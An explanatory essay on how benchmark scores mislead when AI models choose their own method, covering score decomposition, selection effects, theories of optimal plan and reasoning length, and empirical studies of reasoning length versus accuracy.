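# Evaluating AI models that choose the difficulty of their own task

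## What a score measures when the model chooses its own method

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more of it in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers, customers and regulators compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the model succeeds. Early benchmarks consisted mostly of short questions, and a model could respond only by answering them. Current models can choose how to approach a task. A model may write a plan first or start immediately, reason briefly or at length, search the web or rely on what it learned in training, and in some tests decline to answer.

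Many evaluations let the model choose its own method. The score then depends on both which method the model picks and how well it carries that method out, so a better model can score lower than a weaker one. How often this happens is an open question. Stronger models might choose harder methods, which would hold their scores down, but some theory and some evidence suggest the opposite.

### Agents, and what they decide for themselves

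Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and a success criterion, a trial as one attempt at the task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Testers often run several trials per task because output varies from run to run. The guide also separates the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. For example, a booking system may write that it has reserved a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A score based only on outcomes therefore doesn't show how the model worked, because that information is in the transcript.

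An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act, called a harness or scaffold. The scaffold passes the model its task, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. Most of those actions are tool calls. For a weather lookup, for example, a developer describes the tool to the model, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and a place, and the scaffold runs the lookup. Scores therefore measure agents, and only loosely measure models. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled results for 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. They fitted one number for each agent's ability, and they note that this number may reflect the quality of the scaffold and tools. It will also reflect the agent's choice of method.

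A strategy here is one of several ways a model could do a task. Saying that a model "chooses" a strategy means only that its output follows that strategy when the instructions don't specify one. Four such choices come up often.

One choice a model makes is plan granularity, the number of steps it divides a task into. A model asked to move a website to a new database might write a plan with four steps or forty. A plan with fewer steps leaves more to work out within each step but has fewer steps that can go wrong.

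Reasoning models also choose how long to reason. Before answering, they produce reasoning tokens, a stretch of working that is often hidden from the user. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred of these tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Developers can set an "effort" level, but the setting does not fix the amount. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, with Claude deciding on each request whether to reason at all and how much. A model's natural length is the amount of reasoning it produces when nobody sets the amount, and an imposed length is one that an experimenter sets with a budget, a prompt or a cut-off.

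Tool use is also usually optional. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four settings: the model decides whether to call a tool, must call some tool, must call a particular tool, or cannot call any. The first is the default when a developer supplies tools.

Finally, a model may choose whether to attempt a question. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the word "ultracrepidarianism" for the tendency to give opinions on things one does not know about. Its opposite is prudence, the tendency to hold back when unsure.

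A tester who changes one setting may change several parts of the model's method at once. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it continues through a long task before consulting the user.

### The score as a weighted average

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences rather than measurements, and that each one presupposes some theory of what capability is. They find that nearly all reported scores rely on the oldest theory in educational testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. This theory assumes that the error averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. A habit of choosing hard strategies breaks this assumption, because the habit persists from run to run and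 extra trials do not average it out. Jo and Wilson propose a separate term for one such habit, a "deliberation propensity" that captures how freely a model uses computation across tasks.

The role of strategy in a score takes one line to write down. Sort the tasks by the strategy the model used on each. Let $w_k$ be the share of tasks on which it used strategy $k$, and $p_k$ its success rate on those tasks. Then the score is

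$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k .$$

This holds by arithmetic for any model on any benchmark, as long as each task gets exactly one strategy label. It also covers declining a task, which is a strategy with a success rate of zero when tasks are marked only right or wrong.

Now for an illustration with invented numbers. Two models face the same benchmark, and on each task a model plans either coarsely or finely.

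| | Success with a coarse plan | Success with a fine plan | Share of tasks planned finely | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 74% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |

Model A uses coarse plans on 80% of tasks and fine plans on 20%, so its score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. Model B uses coarse plans on 20% and fine plans on 80%, so its score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. B scores ten points higher than A with either kind of plan, but a leaderboard would place it eight points behind. This pattern is known as Simpson's paradox. If B used fine plans on only 20% of tasks, as A does, it would score 84%. Its score falls below A's once it uses fine plans on more than about 53% of tasks.

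Demographers worked out long ago how to split a gap like this. In the 1950s the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different mix of ages, and how much from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace what happened next: in 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version for gaps in wages, neither of them drawing on Kitagawa, and in recent years many writers have run the three names together as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. In the wage setting, as IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* explains, the method separates a "composition" effect, which comes from differences in things like education and experience, from a "structural" one. For benchmarks, strategies take the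 place of age groups and success rates take the place of death rates:

$$S_B - S_A = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k^A + w_k^B}{2}\,(p_k^B - p_k^A)}_{\text{competence}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p_k^A + p_k^B}{2}\,(w_k^B - w_k^A)}_{\text{choice}} .$$

The competence term is B's advantage with each kind of plan, weighted by the two models' average share of that plan. Both average shares are 50%, so the term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = +10 points. The choice term is the difference in the models' shares of each kind of plan, weighted by their average success rate with it. B's share of coarse plans is 60 percentage points lower, at an average success rate of 85%, which lowers its score by 51 points. Its share of fine plans is 60 percentage points higher, at an average success rate of 55%, which raises its score by 33. The choice term is therefore −18 points, and adding the competence term gives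 the gap of −8.

Oaxaca and Sierminska object to the name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder". They show that Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method agree exactly only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A benchmark with pass-or-fail marking and labelled strategies already meets the first two conditions, so their objection matters little here. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and the shares. A tester can therefore apply it to published summaries without the record of every task.

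The averages in the formula are a convention, and using one model's figures instead can change the result. They make no difference in the example, because B leads by ten points with either plan. If B instead succeeded on 75% of tasks with a fine plan, it would score 78% overall and lead by four points. The choice term would then be −18 using A's success rates, −9 using B's, and −13.5 using the average. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the overlap between competence and choice separately. An evaluator who publishes a single figure for "the effect of choice" should state which success rates it is based on.

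### Where the success rates come from

The formula's first term, labeled "competence", also depends on which tasks the model chooses each strategy for. Execution competence is how often a model succeeds with a strategy when it must use that strategy on every task in a set, whereas the $p_k$ in the score identity is the success rate only on the tasks where the model picked that strategy. If a model picks fine plans for hard tasks, its success rate with fine plans will look poor even if it is good at fine planning.

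The same table can arise in a quite different way. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and that B's true success rates are these:

| Model B | Easy tasks (20% of the set) | Hard tasks (80% of the set) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse plan | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Fine plan | 95% | 60% | 67% |

B plans coarsely on the easy tasks and finely on the hard ones. A tester who reads the transcripts will find 90% success with coarse plans, 60% with fine plans, fine plans on 80% of tasks and a score of 66%, all of which match B's row in the first table. B's choices here are good, and banning fine plans would lower its score from 66% to 50%. But the formula will again attribute an 18-point loss to bad choices.

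The claim that B is better at both kinds of plan also fails. Model A solved 64% of the benchmark with coarse plans (80% success on 80% of the tasks), so it would solve at least 64% if it had to plan coarsely on every task, provided that the requirement itself did not disrupt its work. B would solve 50%. A is therefore the better coarse planner, even though its observed success rate with coarse plans is ten points lower than B's.

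This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases where a model chose a strategy differ from those where it did not. It can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, a model that declines the questions it finds hard will have a high success rate on the ones it attempts, but that rate is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

According to developers' manuals, models are designed to adjust how long they reason to the difficulty of the task. OpenAI describes its models as spending fewer tokens on simple tasks and thinking harder on complex ones, and Anthropic describes Claude as answering a simple factual question directly but reasoning more deeply about a hard debugging problem. Krsteski and Meyer note more generally that the difficulty of a task can affect both an agent's success rate and its strategy. Any split that uses success rates from freely made choices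 is therefore suspect until somebody shows that the choices were unrelated to difficulty.

Such a demonstration is possible in principle, for example when the model's strategy is chosen at random. The more direct remedy is to compare a free-choice condition, in which the model picks its own strategy, with forced conditions, in which it must use one named strategy on every task. Econometricians also have formal models that try to correct for selection afterwards. Forcing a strategy is not always possible. According to Anthropic's *定义工具*, the Chinese edition of its page on tools, several of the newest Claude models reject the settings that force a tool call, and on the models that accept them, a forced call skips the reasoning that would otherwise come first.

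Forced rates also leave part of a model's score unexplained. The version of B that plans finely only on hard tasks has forced rates of 50% and 67% and free shares of 20% and 80%, respectively. It would score 63.6% if it assigned its fine plans to tasks at random, but it scores 66%. The extra 2.4 points come from using the right plan on the right task. Strategy choice thus has two parts, how often a model uses each strategy and on which tasks, and comparing overall shares measures only the first.

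### A harder route or a harder goal

Even with perfect success rates, someone has to decide whether B's 18 lost points should count against it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a paper on how agents behave when power or resources would help them, makes the usual distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to choose). Strategy choice looks like a propensity, but it may also be part of a model's capability, depending on what the harder strategy was for.

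Sometimes a harder strategy achieves nothing more than an easier one would. Suppose two models must fix the same bug in a program, and the same tests determine whether they succeed. One changes a single line, while the other rewrites the module and breaks something in the process. The rewrite had no added benefit, and choosing it was a mistake that competent programmers avoid. In such cases, choosing badly is part of what makes the model less capable, so a score corrected for that choice would overstate the model's ability.

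Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build a measurement model around choices that can be wrong in this way. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one settles for the $10, and both fail. An ordinary ability curve cannot describe this, because it only ever rises: more ability, more success. Theirs is a hill. With $\theta$ for the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ for the lower and upper limits that a task tolerates, $a$ for how sharply success falls off at those limits, and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped logistic function, the chance of success is proportional to

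$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1, which leaves the familiar ability curve. On this account, an ability is a tendency that can't be too strong.

They tested the idea on six families of models, pushing them towards one extreme or the other of each tendency. The questions were easy enough that failures would reflect tendency and not lack of skill. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and tendency and capability together predicted better than either alone. This is decent evidence that forecasts of performance should account for a model's choices, but weaker evidence about planning or reasoning length, since the four tendencies measured were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions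 on matters beyond one's knowledge). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides material for measuring a wider set of tendencies, following the same model.

In other cases the model takes on a harder goal with a more valuable result. If two models are asked to prove something useful about a class of networks, one might prove a special case while the other tries for the general theorem. The second shows more chosen ambition, which is how demanding a strategy or goal a model takes on when an easier one was available. Here the ambition may be worth the added difficulty, but a grader that gives one point for any valid proof gives no extra credit for the general theorem. Anthropic reports a small example of the same mismatch. Given a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for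 the customer than the test's author had in mind, but the grader marked it as a failure.

We can fix this by adding values to the identity, so that the total becomes $\sum_k w_k p_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is what a success of kind $k$ is worth. Suppose the success rates in the first table are forced ones, "fine" is the harder goal, and a success on the easier goal is worth 1. B then delivers more than A if a success on the harder goal is worth more than about 1.2. But B would deliver even more by always choosing the easier goal, unless a success on the harder goal is worth more than 1.5, which is B's success rate on the easier goal divided by its rate on the harder one. If the value is between about 1.2 and 1.5, B delivers more than A but chooses the harder goal too often.

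Somebody has to supply the values, and often no neutral party can. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting separate scores. It gives a model a decision with conflicting aims, such as assigning work to favour either efficiency or equality among workers, and reports a "litmus score" for how the model trades one against the other. A competency score measures how well the model does in the same or a very similar setting with a single clear objective, and a third score measures whether its choices are consistent enough to be meaningful. The litmus score depends on competency because a model that cannot optimise for either aim has not meaningfully traded them off. More recent models generally did better on competency and consistency.

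An evaluator may want to know what a system does when left alone, or what it could do. When a model chooses a harder route to the same goal, the natural question is what it does when left alone, and the plain score measures that. A customer who gives B a list of tasks and lets it choose its method will get 66% of them done, even though B had a 90% method available. When a model chooses a harder goal, the plain score is misleading because the models were not attempting the same thing. It makes more sense to compare what each could do when both must pursue the same goal, and to report their preference for ambitious goals separately.

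The purpose of a test can override this. If the worry is that somebody will misuse B, its 90% method counts even when the difference is only in the route taken, because the misuser can tell B to plan coarsely. Developers already offer default performance and highest capability as separate settings. Anthropic's documentation lists "high" as Claude's default effort level and "max" as the level for the highest capability. A score at the default setting therefore describes the product as most people will use it, but may understate what the model can do.

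## Theory: how finely a capable model should divide a task

Suppose a model has to add up 25 numbers, which takes 24 additions. It could do one addition per step, in 24 easy steps, or six per step, in four harder ones. Small steps are easier to get right, but there are more of them, and an error in any step makes the total wrong. A model that gets each small step right 99% of the time will finish all 24 without a mistake 79% of the time. To match that in four steps, it would have to get each large step right 94% of the time.

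Several research groups have turned this trade-off into a formula for the best number of steps. They write mostly about chain of thought, the working a model produces before its answer, but the same reasoning applies to how finely a model divides a plan. The reasoning also bears on whether stronger models choose harder strategies, because it shows which plans a stronger model ought to choose.

### Steps that can fail in two ways

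In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse sums like the one above. Let $T$ be the number of additions, $n$ the number of steps and $M$ the model's capability, meaning roughly the most additions it can handle in one step. Each step can go wrong in two ways. The model may lose its place and write down the wrong numbers to add, with a probability $\sigma$ that grows with the length of the whole problem. Or it may write down the right numbers and add them wrongly, with probability $T/(nM)$, which is the size of the step as a fraction of what the model can handle. If any error ruins the answer, the success rate is

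$$A(n) = \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{nM}\right)\right]^n ,$$

where $\alpha$ does not depend on $n$. Wu and colleagues prove that this rises and then falls as $n$ grows, an inverted U. To find the peak, write $u$ for the chance of adding wrongly, $T/(nM)$, and set the derivative of $\ln A$ to zero:

$$\frac{u}{1-u} + \ln(1-u) = -\ln(1-\sigma), \qquad n^* = \frac{T}{uM}.$$

The first equation contains $\sigma$ but not $M$, so the best $u$ is the same for strong and weak models. A model with twice the capability should therefore take half as many steps, each twice as large. It will get each step right exactly as often as the weaker model, and its whole advantage comes from taking fewer steps.

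Wu and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with five to nine layers, on addition problems in which a marker set the number of additions per step. The deeper models did best with fewer steps. They report the same trend in a family of public models, where the best number of steps on hard competition problems fell from 14 for the smallest model to 4 for the largest.

The result depends on the assumption that capability enters the formula only through $M$, with $\sigma$ the same for every model. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that their smallest and largest models were about equally good at writing out the numbers to add. That is a reasonable basis for treating $\sigma$ as constant across a few small networks that only do addition. It is a much weaker basis for two generations of commercial models, which may well differ in how often they lose track of where they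 are in a task. If $\sigma$ does fall from one generation to the next, the same equations give a larger optimal number of steps, about 85% larger when $\sigma$ drops from 4% to 1%.

An appendix relaxes the assumption that the chance of adding wrongly is exactly $T/(nM)$. The general version proves only that a lower bound on the best number of steps falls as capability rises, so the best number itself could stay the same.

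### Choices among many answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from classification instead of arithmetic. They treat a question as a choice among $m$ possible answers, which the model has learned from $D$ training examples. The inputs vary in $d$ independent directions, called the intrinsic dimension. As $m$ grows, there are fewer examples of each answer, and the regions of input space that belong to different answers lie closer together, so the model has to draw sharper boundaries. Each effect multiplies the error by $m^{1/d}$, which gives

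$$\text{error} \propto m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}.$$

The argument gives only an upper bound on the error, and it assumes that the boundaries are no sharper than necessary. In experiments by Nadgir and colleagues on image classification and artificial data, the error did follow a power law of this kind.

Now let the model reach one of $N$ answers through a series of smaller choices. The numbers of options at each step multiply to $N$, while the errors at most add up. The total is lowest when every step has the same number of options, $m^* = \exp(d/2)$, and the best number of steps is

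$$n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln N .$$

Suppose a task has 729 possible answers and $d=2$, so the error of each choice is proportional to its number of options. One choice among 729 gives 729 units of error. Two choices among 27 give a total of 54 units, three among 9 give 27, and six among 3 give 18. Nadgir and colleagues represent extra thinking as a longer path with several routes to each answer. Dividing the task much further does not help, because with twelve steps each step has in effect $\sqrt{3}$ options and the total rises to about 21 units.

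They add that the best length should fall as models become more capable, because a larger model's internal states capture more of the directions that matter to the task, which raises $d$ in the formula. In the example, going from $d=2$ to $d=4$ would halve the best number of steps, from 6.6 to 3.3.

This is a remark, not a theorem, and the error formula supports it less than it might seem to. With everything else fixed, a higher $d$ makes the error *larger* whenever the number of training examples exceeds $m^2$, so the benefit of capturing more directions has to come from something the formula leaves out. A model can also improve by learning from more examples. In the theory, this doesn't shorten the best chain as capturing more directions does, because it reduces the error by the same factor at every length.

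Nadgir and colleagues limit their claims to tasks such as logic, mathematics and coding, where the model can identify plausible next steps and the hard part is picking the right one. The theory does not cover open-ended work, in which a model may fail to generate the right step. They also concede that $m$ and $d$ are hard to measure for real tasks, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how finely a particular model should plan.

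### What makes a task long

Other theories explain the same curve differently. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) describes the best reasoning length as a balance between underfitting and overfitting, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) traces errors to limited attention rather than to the difficulty of each step. Like Wu and colleagues, *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* finds that harder tasks call for longer reasoning, though "harder" could mean several things.

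Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, describe tasks as finite automata, simple machines that move from one state to another as they read their input. This separates the number of moves the machine makes, called the run length, from the number of states it needs. To work out whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, a machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but for the string 00110 it makes five moves. Lee and colleagues varied the run length and the number of states across ten tasks, and looked for the response length at which each model was most often right. On average, this best length had a correlation of 0.80 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states. The second correlation varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.

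This fits Wu and colleagues' formula, in which a longer sum needs more steps, better than it fits Nadgir and colleagues'. Several of Lee's tasks have a yes-or-no answer however long the input is. With only two possible answers, Nadgir and colleagues' formula would give the same $n^*$ for a string of five bits as for one of fifty. The conflict arises because Nadgir and colleagues assume that inputs with the same answer lie together in one region, whereas changing a single bit of a string switches the answer between even and odd. In their own test, where each answer is 0 or 1, they avoid the problem by counting the branches of the reasoning tree as the possible answers.

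Lee and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, were more accurate than ordinary models and had longer best lengths. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models need less reasoning. It doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because they count steps and Lee and colleagues count tokens. The lengths were also natural ones, so selection effects may distort them. But the finding is what one would expect if some kinds of training improve a model in a way that makes longer reasoning more useful.

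### Two ways to improve

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how that could happen. Let a model's success rate $p$ with a plan of $n$ steps be given by

$$\ln p = -\frac{K}{n\,a} - n\,e ,$$

where $K$ is the size of the task, $a$ is the model's skill within a step, and $e$ is the error that each extra step adds. The first term shrinks as the steps get smaller and the second grows as they multiply. This is close to Wu and colleagues' model: when errors are small, the part of their formula that depends on $n$ has exactly this shape, with $K = T^2/2$, $a = M^2$ and $e = \sigma$. The best plan has

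$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{K}{a\,e}}$$

steps. For a task of size $K=4$, four models compare as follows.

| | $a$ | $e$ | Best number of steps | Success at its best | Success with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.04 | 10 | 45% | 37% |
| More skill within a step | 4 | 0.04 | 5 | 67% | 43% |
| Less error per extra step | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 82% | 78% |

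Quadrupling the skill within a step and quartering the error per extra step each raise the model's best success rate from 45% to 67%. But the first halves the best number of steps and the second doubles it, so a model that makes both improvements should still plan in ten steps. The best number of steps depends on the product of $a$ and $e$, which can rise or fall as a model becomes more capable.

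Wu and colleagues' prediction that stronger models should take fewer steps therefore applies to models that improve mainly at the work within each step. We need empirical evidence, beyond the theory, to determine whether new models improve more in this way or by losing their place less often.

### From the best plan to the chosen plan

The second model in the table also shows how a better model can score lower. If it plans in 20 steps, it succeeds 43% of the time, below the original model's 45% with ten steps. Yet it beats the original model whenever both use the same number of steps.

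The better model can have a lower success rate than the weaker one only if it chooses its plan badly. If it does at least as well as the weaker model with every plan, it can copy the weaker model's plan and do no worse. So this reversal cannot occur in any theory where models choose the plan with the highest success rate.

The second model's choice also has to be quite bad for it to fall behind the original, because the curve is flat near its peak. It stays ahead with anything from 2 to 18 steps, so planning too finely only puts it behind if it uses nearly four times the best number of steps.

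Wu and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their addition experiments. They trained a six-layer model only on worked solutions of the best length for its size, and a nine-layer model on solutions of mixed lengths. When both could choose their own step size, the smaller model scored higher. However, the training could have improved the smaller model's execution as well as its choice of step size, and the comparison does not separate the two. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), large public models scored lower than small ones on some problems from two benchmarks, but an instruction to be brief put them ahead.

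Training data may be one reason a model divides a task badly. Wu and colleagues point out that developers often train models of different sizes on the same worked solutions, so a large model may learn to take steps that suit a small one.

In theory, reinforcement learning should correct this. Wu and colleagues model the choice of length as a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, each with its own chance of success, and prove that training settles on the best one. They also used reinforcement learning to train a small model that started with an even mix of lengths. On problems with 24 additions, the model was right 96% of the time with five steps, 95% with six, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. As training went on, it chose five steps increasingly often.

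The proof covers a single kind of task, with a reward only for correct answers. A model trained on one mix of tasks and tested on another may keep choosing lengths that suited the first mix but not the second. Training also does little to separate the best length from those close to it. In the proof, training makes a length more or less likely according to how far its success rate is from the model's current average, so it barely distinguishes five steps from six. Choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by only one percentage point.

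Theory predicts that stronger models choose harder strategies only in one sense of "harder". Wu and colleagues predict that models that improve within steps will choose strategies with more demanding steps. But when one strategy is harder in the sense that it is less likely to succeed, and an easier one would reach the same goal, the theory predicts that any model whose training has taught it to choose well will choose the easier one.

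### How far the assumptions hold

All of this assumes that each extra step adds an independent chance of failure, but real errors often share a cause. With a 4% chance of error per step, a 20-step plan succeeds 44% of the time if the errors are independent. If they all come from one misreading of the task, which spoils either every step or none, the plan succeeds 96% of the time. In that case, extra steps don't increase the risk of failure, so a finer plan is never worse. Wu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which random errors may depend on one another, but there they prove the inverted U only for an upper bound on the success rate.

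The formulas also treat every mistake as final, whereas current reasoning models often go back and check their work. Suppose the original model in the table learns to catch three-quarters of the errors that extra steps add. Its $e$ then falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and its best plan goes from 10 steps to 20. This may be part of why Lee and colleagues found longer best lengths in models trained to reason. But checking could also catch mistakes within a step, which would have the same effect as a higher $a$ and favour coarser plans. If recovery were perfect, there might be no penalty for length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes a pattern closer to this, in which a model solves a question once its reasoning passes a certain length and fails below it.

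Equal steps are also a simplifying assumption. A software task may consist of one difficult design decision and a lot of routine editing, and a single step count describes a plan for such a task poorly. In the illustration, the best number of steps grows with the square root of the task's size. If a job has one part of size 4 and another of size 1, the original model should use ten steps for the larger part and five for the smaller. A tester who counts only the total would not see whether the model divided the steps correctly between the parts.

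For models that choose the difficulty of their own task, the most important assumption in these theories is that the goal is fixed. If the more skilled model, with $a=4$, takes on a task four times as large, with $K=16$, its best plan has ten steps and succeeds 45% of the time, exactly the same as the weaker model's on the smaller task. An evaluator who saw only the number of steps and the score could not tell the two models apart. The theories cover only how to divide a given task, so they also don't determine which goal a model will pick.

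### Plan length in a classical planning test

Evidence about the plans of real models is thinner than evidence about their reasoning length. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a conventional program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. The 93 problems came from five standard settings, such as stacking blocks, running an elevator and mixing drinks. The models date from February 2025 or earlier, so the results are history and say little about what current models can do. Some of the averages were:

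| | Actions in plan | Actions carried out before a rule was broken | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 39.6 | 39.6 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37.3 | 16.0 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | 39.0 | 19.9 | 63% |
| GPT-o1 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 63% |
| Llama 405B Instruct | 25.5 | 3.6 | 5% |

The Claude models wrote longer plans as they improved, but this is almost no evidence that stronger models plan more finely. The problems came with a fixed list of actions, such as picking up a block or moving a lift to another floor, and a model couldn't merge two actions into a larger one. Claude Sonnet 3.5's short plans mostly left out actions that the task needed. In the drinks problems, for example, it wrote about 15 actions where Fast Downward used 99, and it solved none of the problems.

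Across the nine models, average plan length and success rate correlated at about 0.36, which is little evidence of a link with so few models. Some of the average lengths are also hard to interpret. For example, GPT-o1's average is low partly because the model sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution and gave no plan.

The study's results fit the idea that errors build up over long plans. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking solved every block-stacking problem, with plans averaging 20 actions, but only one of the 14 drinks problems, where its plans averaged 100 actions and broke a rule after about 21. However, the two settings differ in more than length. The drinks problems have stricter rules, and Goebel and Zips suspect that models may have seen solutions to the more familiar block-stacking problems in training.

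Agents that write plans in ordinary language choose the size of their steps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes "analysis paralysis" in these agents, in which a plan becomes more and more complex and the agent never carries it out. That would be a failure from planning too finely, but the survey's description does not show whether stronger models are more prone to it. To find out, a tester would have to compare how models perform when they choose the level of detail with how they perform when forced to use each of several levels.

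## Observation: what the natural length of reasoning shows

The easiest way to study how a model chooses its strategy is to record what it does without intervening. Researchers have mostly done this with the length of reasoning, because tokens are easy to count. They collect many answers and check whether longer reasoning is associated with higher or lower accuracy.

Longer reasoning usually goes with fewer correct answers. The extra reasoning might make answers less accurate, but models might also reason longer when they are already likely to fail. To separate these explanations, researchers have compared answers with increasingly more in common, starting with answers to different questions and ending with answers that follow the same plan.

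### Answers to different questions

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, gave four reasoning models 150 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics questions. Each model answered each problem three times. For each model, Zhai and colleagues sorted the 450 answers by length and divided them into ten groups of 45. These are some of the accuracies:

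| | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth | Average length of the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 62% | 44% | 4,525 words |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 91% | 51% | 24% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 67% | 73% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 69% | 84% | 8,898 words |

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's output, were much less accurate in their longest answers. QwQ's accuracy declined less, and Qwen3's partly recovered in the group with its longest answers. Zhai and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is a sign of difficulty in R1 and R1-Distill-7B, but a default style in QwQ and Qwen3. They call the relationship in Qwen3 "essentially flat", which understates the drop from 100% in its second-shortest group to 69% in its second-longest. However, the groups are small, and Qwen3's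 recovery from 69% to 84% amounts to seven answers.

Part of the steep drop may come from a limit on answer length, which Zhai and colleagues give as 8,192 tokens. The limit cannot have applied to Qwen3, whose longest answers average more words than that. But the longest answers of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B fit under it. If the limit did apply to them, it would have cut off some of their longest answers before they reached a result.

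Selection by difficulty is a bigger problem. The groups contain different questions, and if models reason longer on the hard ones, their long answers will be wrong more often even when the extra reasoning does no harm. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sorted science questions by the models' average reasoning length and found that accuracy fell as that length rose.

Sorting questions by labelled difficulty only partly solves this. Zhai and colleagues also drew separate curves for the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 and reported the same contrast between models. But human labels can miss what makes a question hard for a model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hägele and colleagues found that models reasoned for similar lengths across the three categories that human experts rated hardest. Yet different models reasoned at length on largely the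 same questions.

Average length is also a poor guide to which of two models is stronger. Across all ten groups in Zhai and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,100 words per answer and Qwen3 about 2,900, but they were almost equally accurate, at 80% and 81%.

### Answers to the same question

A more careful method is to sample the same question many times and check whether the longer attempts do worse than the shorter ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this with ten reasoning models, collecting 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 questions of GPQA's hardest subset. They subtracted each question's average length and average correctness from the values for each attempt, so that only differences between attempts at the same question remained. Questions that a model always or never got right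 dropped out, because the attempts did not differ in correctness.

For most models, longer attempts were right less often on both sets of questions. The link was clearest on hard mathematics questions. On easier ones the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with more reasoning. Feng and colleagues note that their result agrees with *Don't Overthink It* (Hassid et al., 2025), which also favoured shorter reasoning.

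This rules out the difficulty of the question as the explanation, but attempts at one question can still differ in ways that affect both length and accuracy. For most models, for example, Feng and colleagues mixed attempts at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. If a higher temperature makes a model's reasoning both longer and less accurate, mixing temperatures would add to the correlation.

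A more important difference is that some attempts get stuck. Suppose that in 60% of its attempts at some question, a model finds a good approach immediately, reasons for 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40%, it starts with an approach that fails and then switches to another. These attempts take 4,000 tokens and are right 50% of the time. The long attempts do much worse than the short ones, but they would do even worse without the extra reasoning. If a tester stopped every attempt at 1,000 tokens, the model would have to answer from a failed start in the stuck attempts, and might be right in only 20% of them. Its overall accuracy would fall from 74% to 62%.

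Feng and colleagues provide good evidence that getting stuck matters for accuracy. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to diagram the steps in each attempt and mark those that belonged to abandoned approaches. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models on both sets of questions, which length did not.

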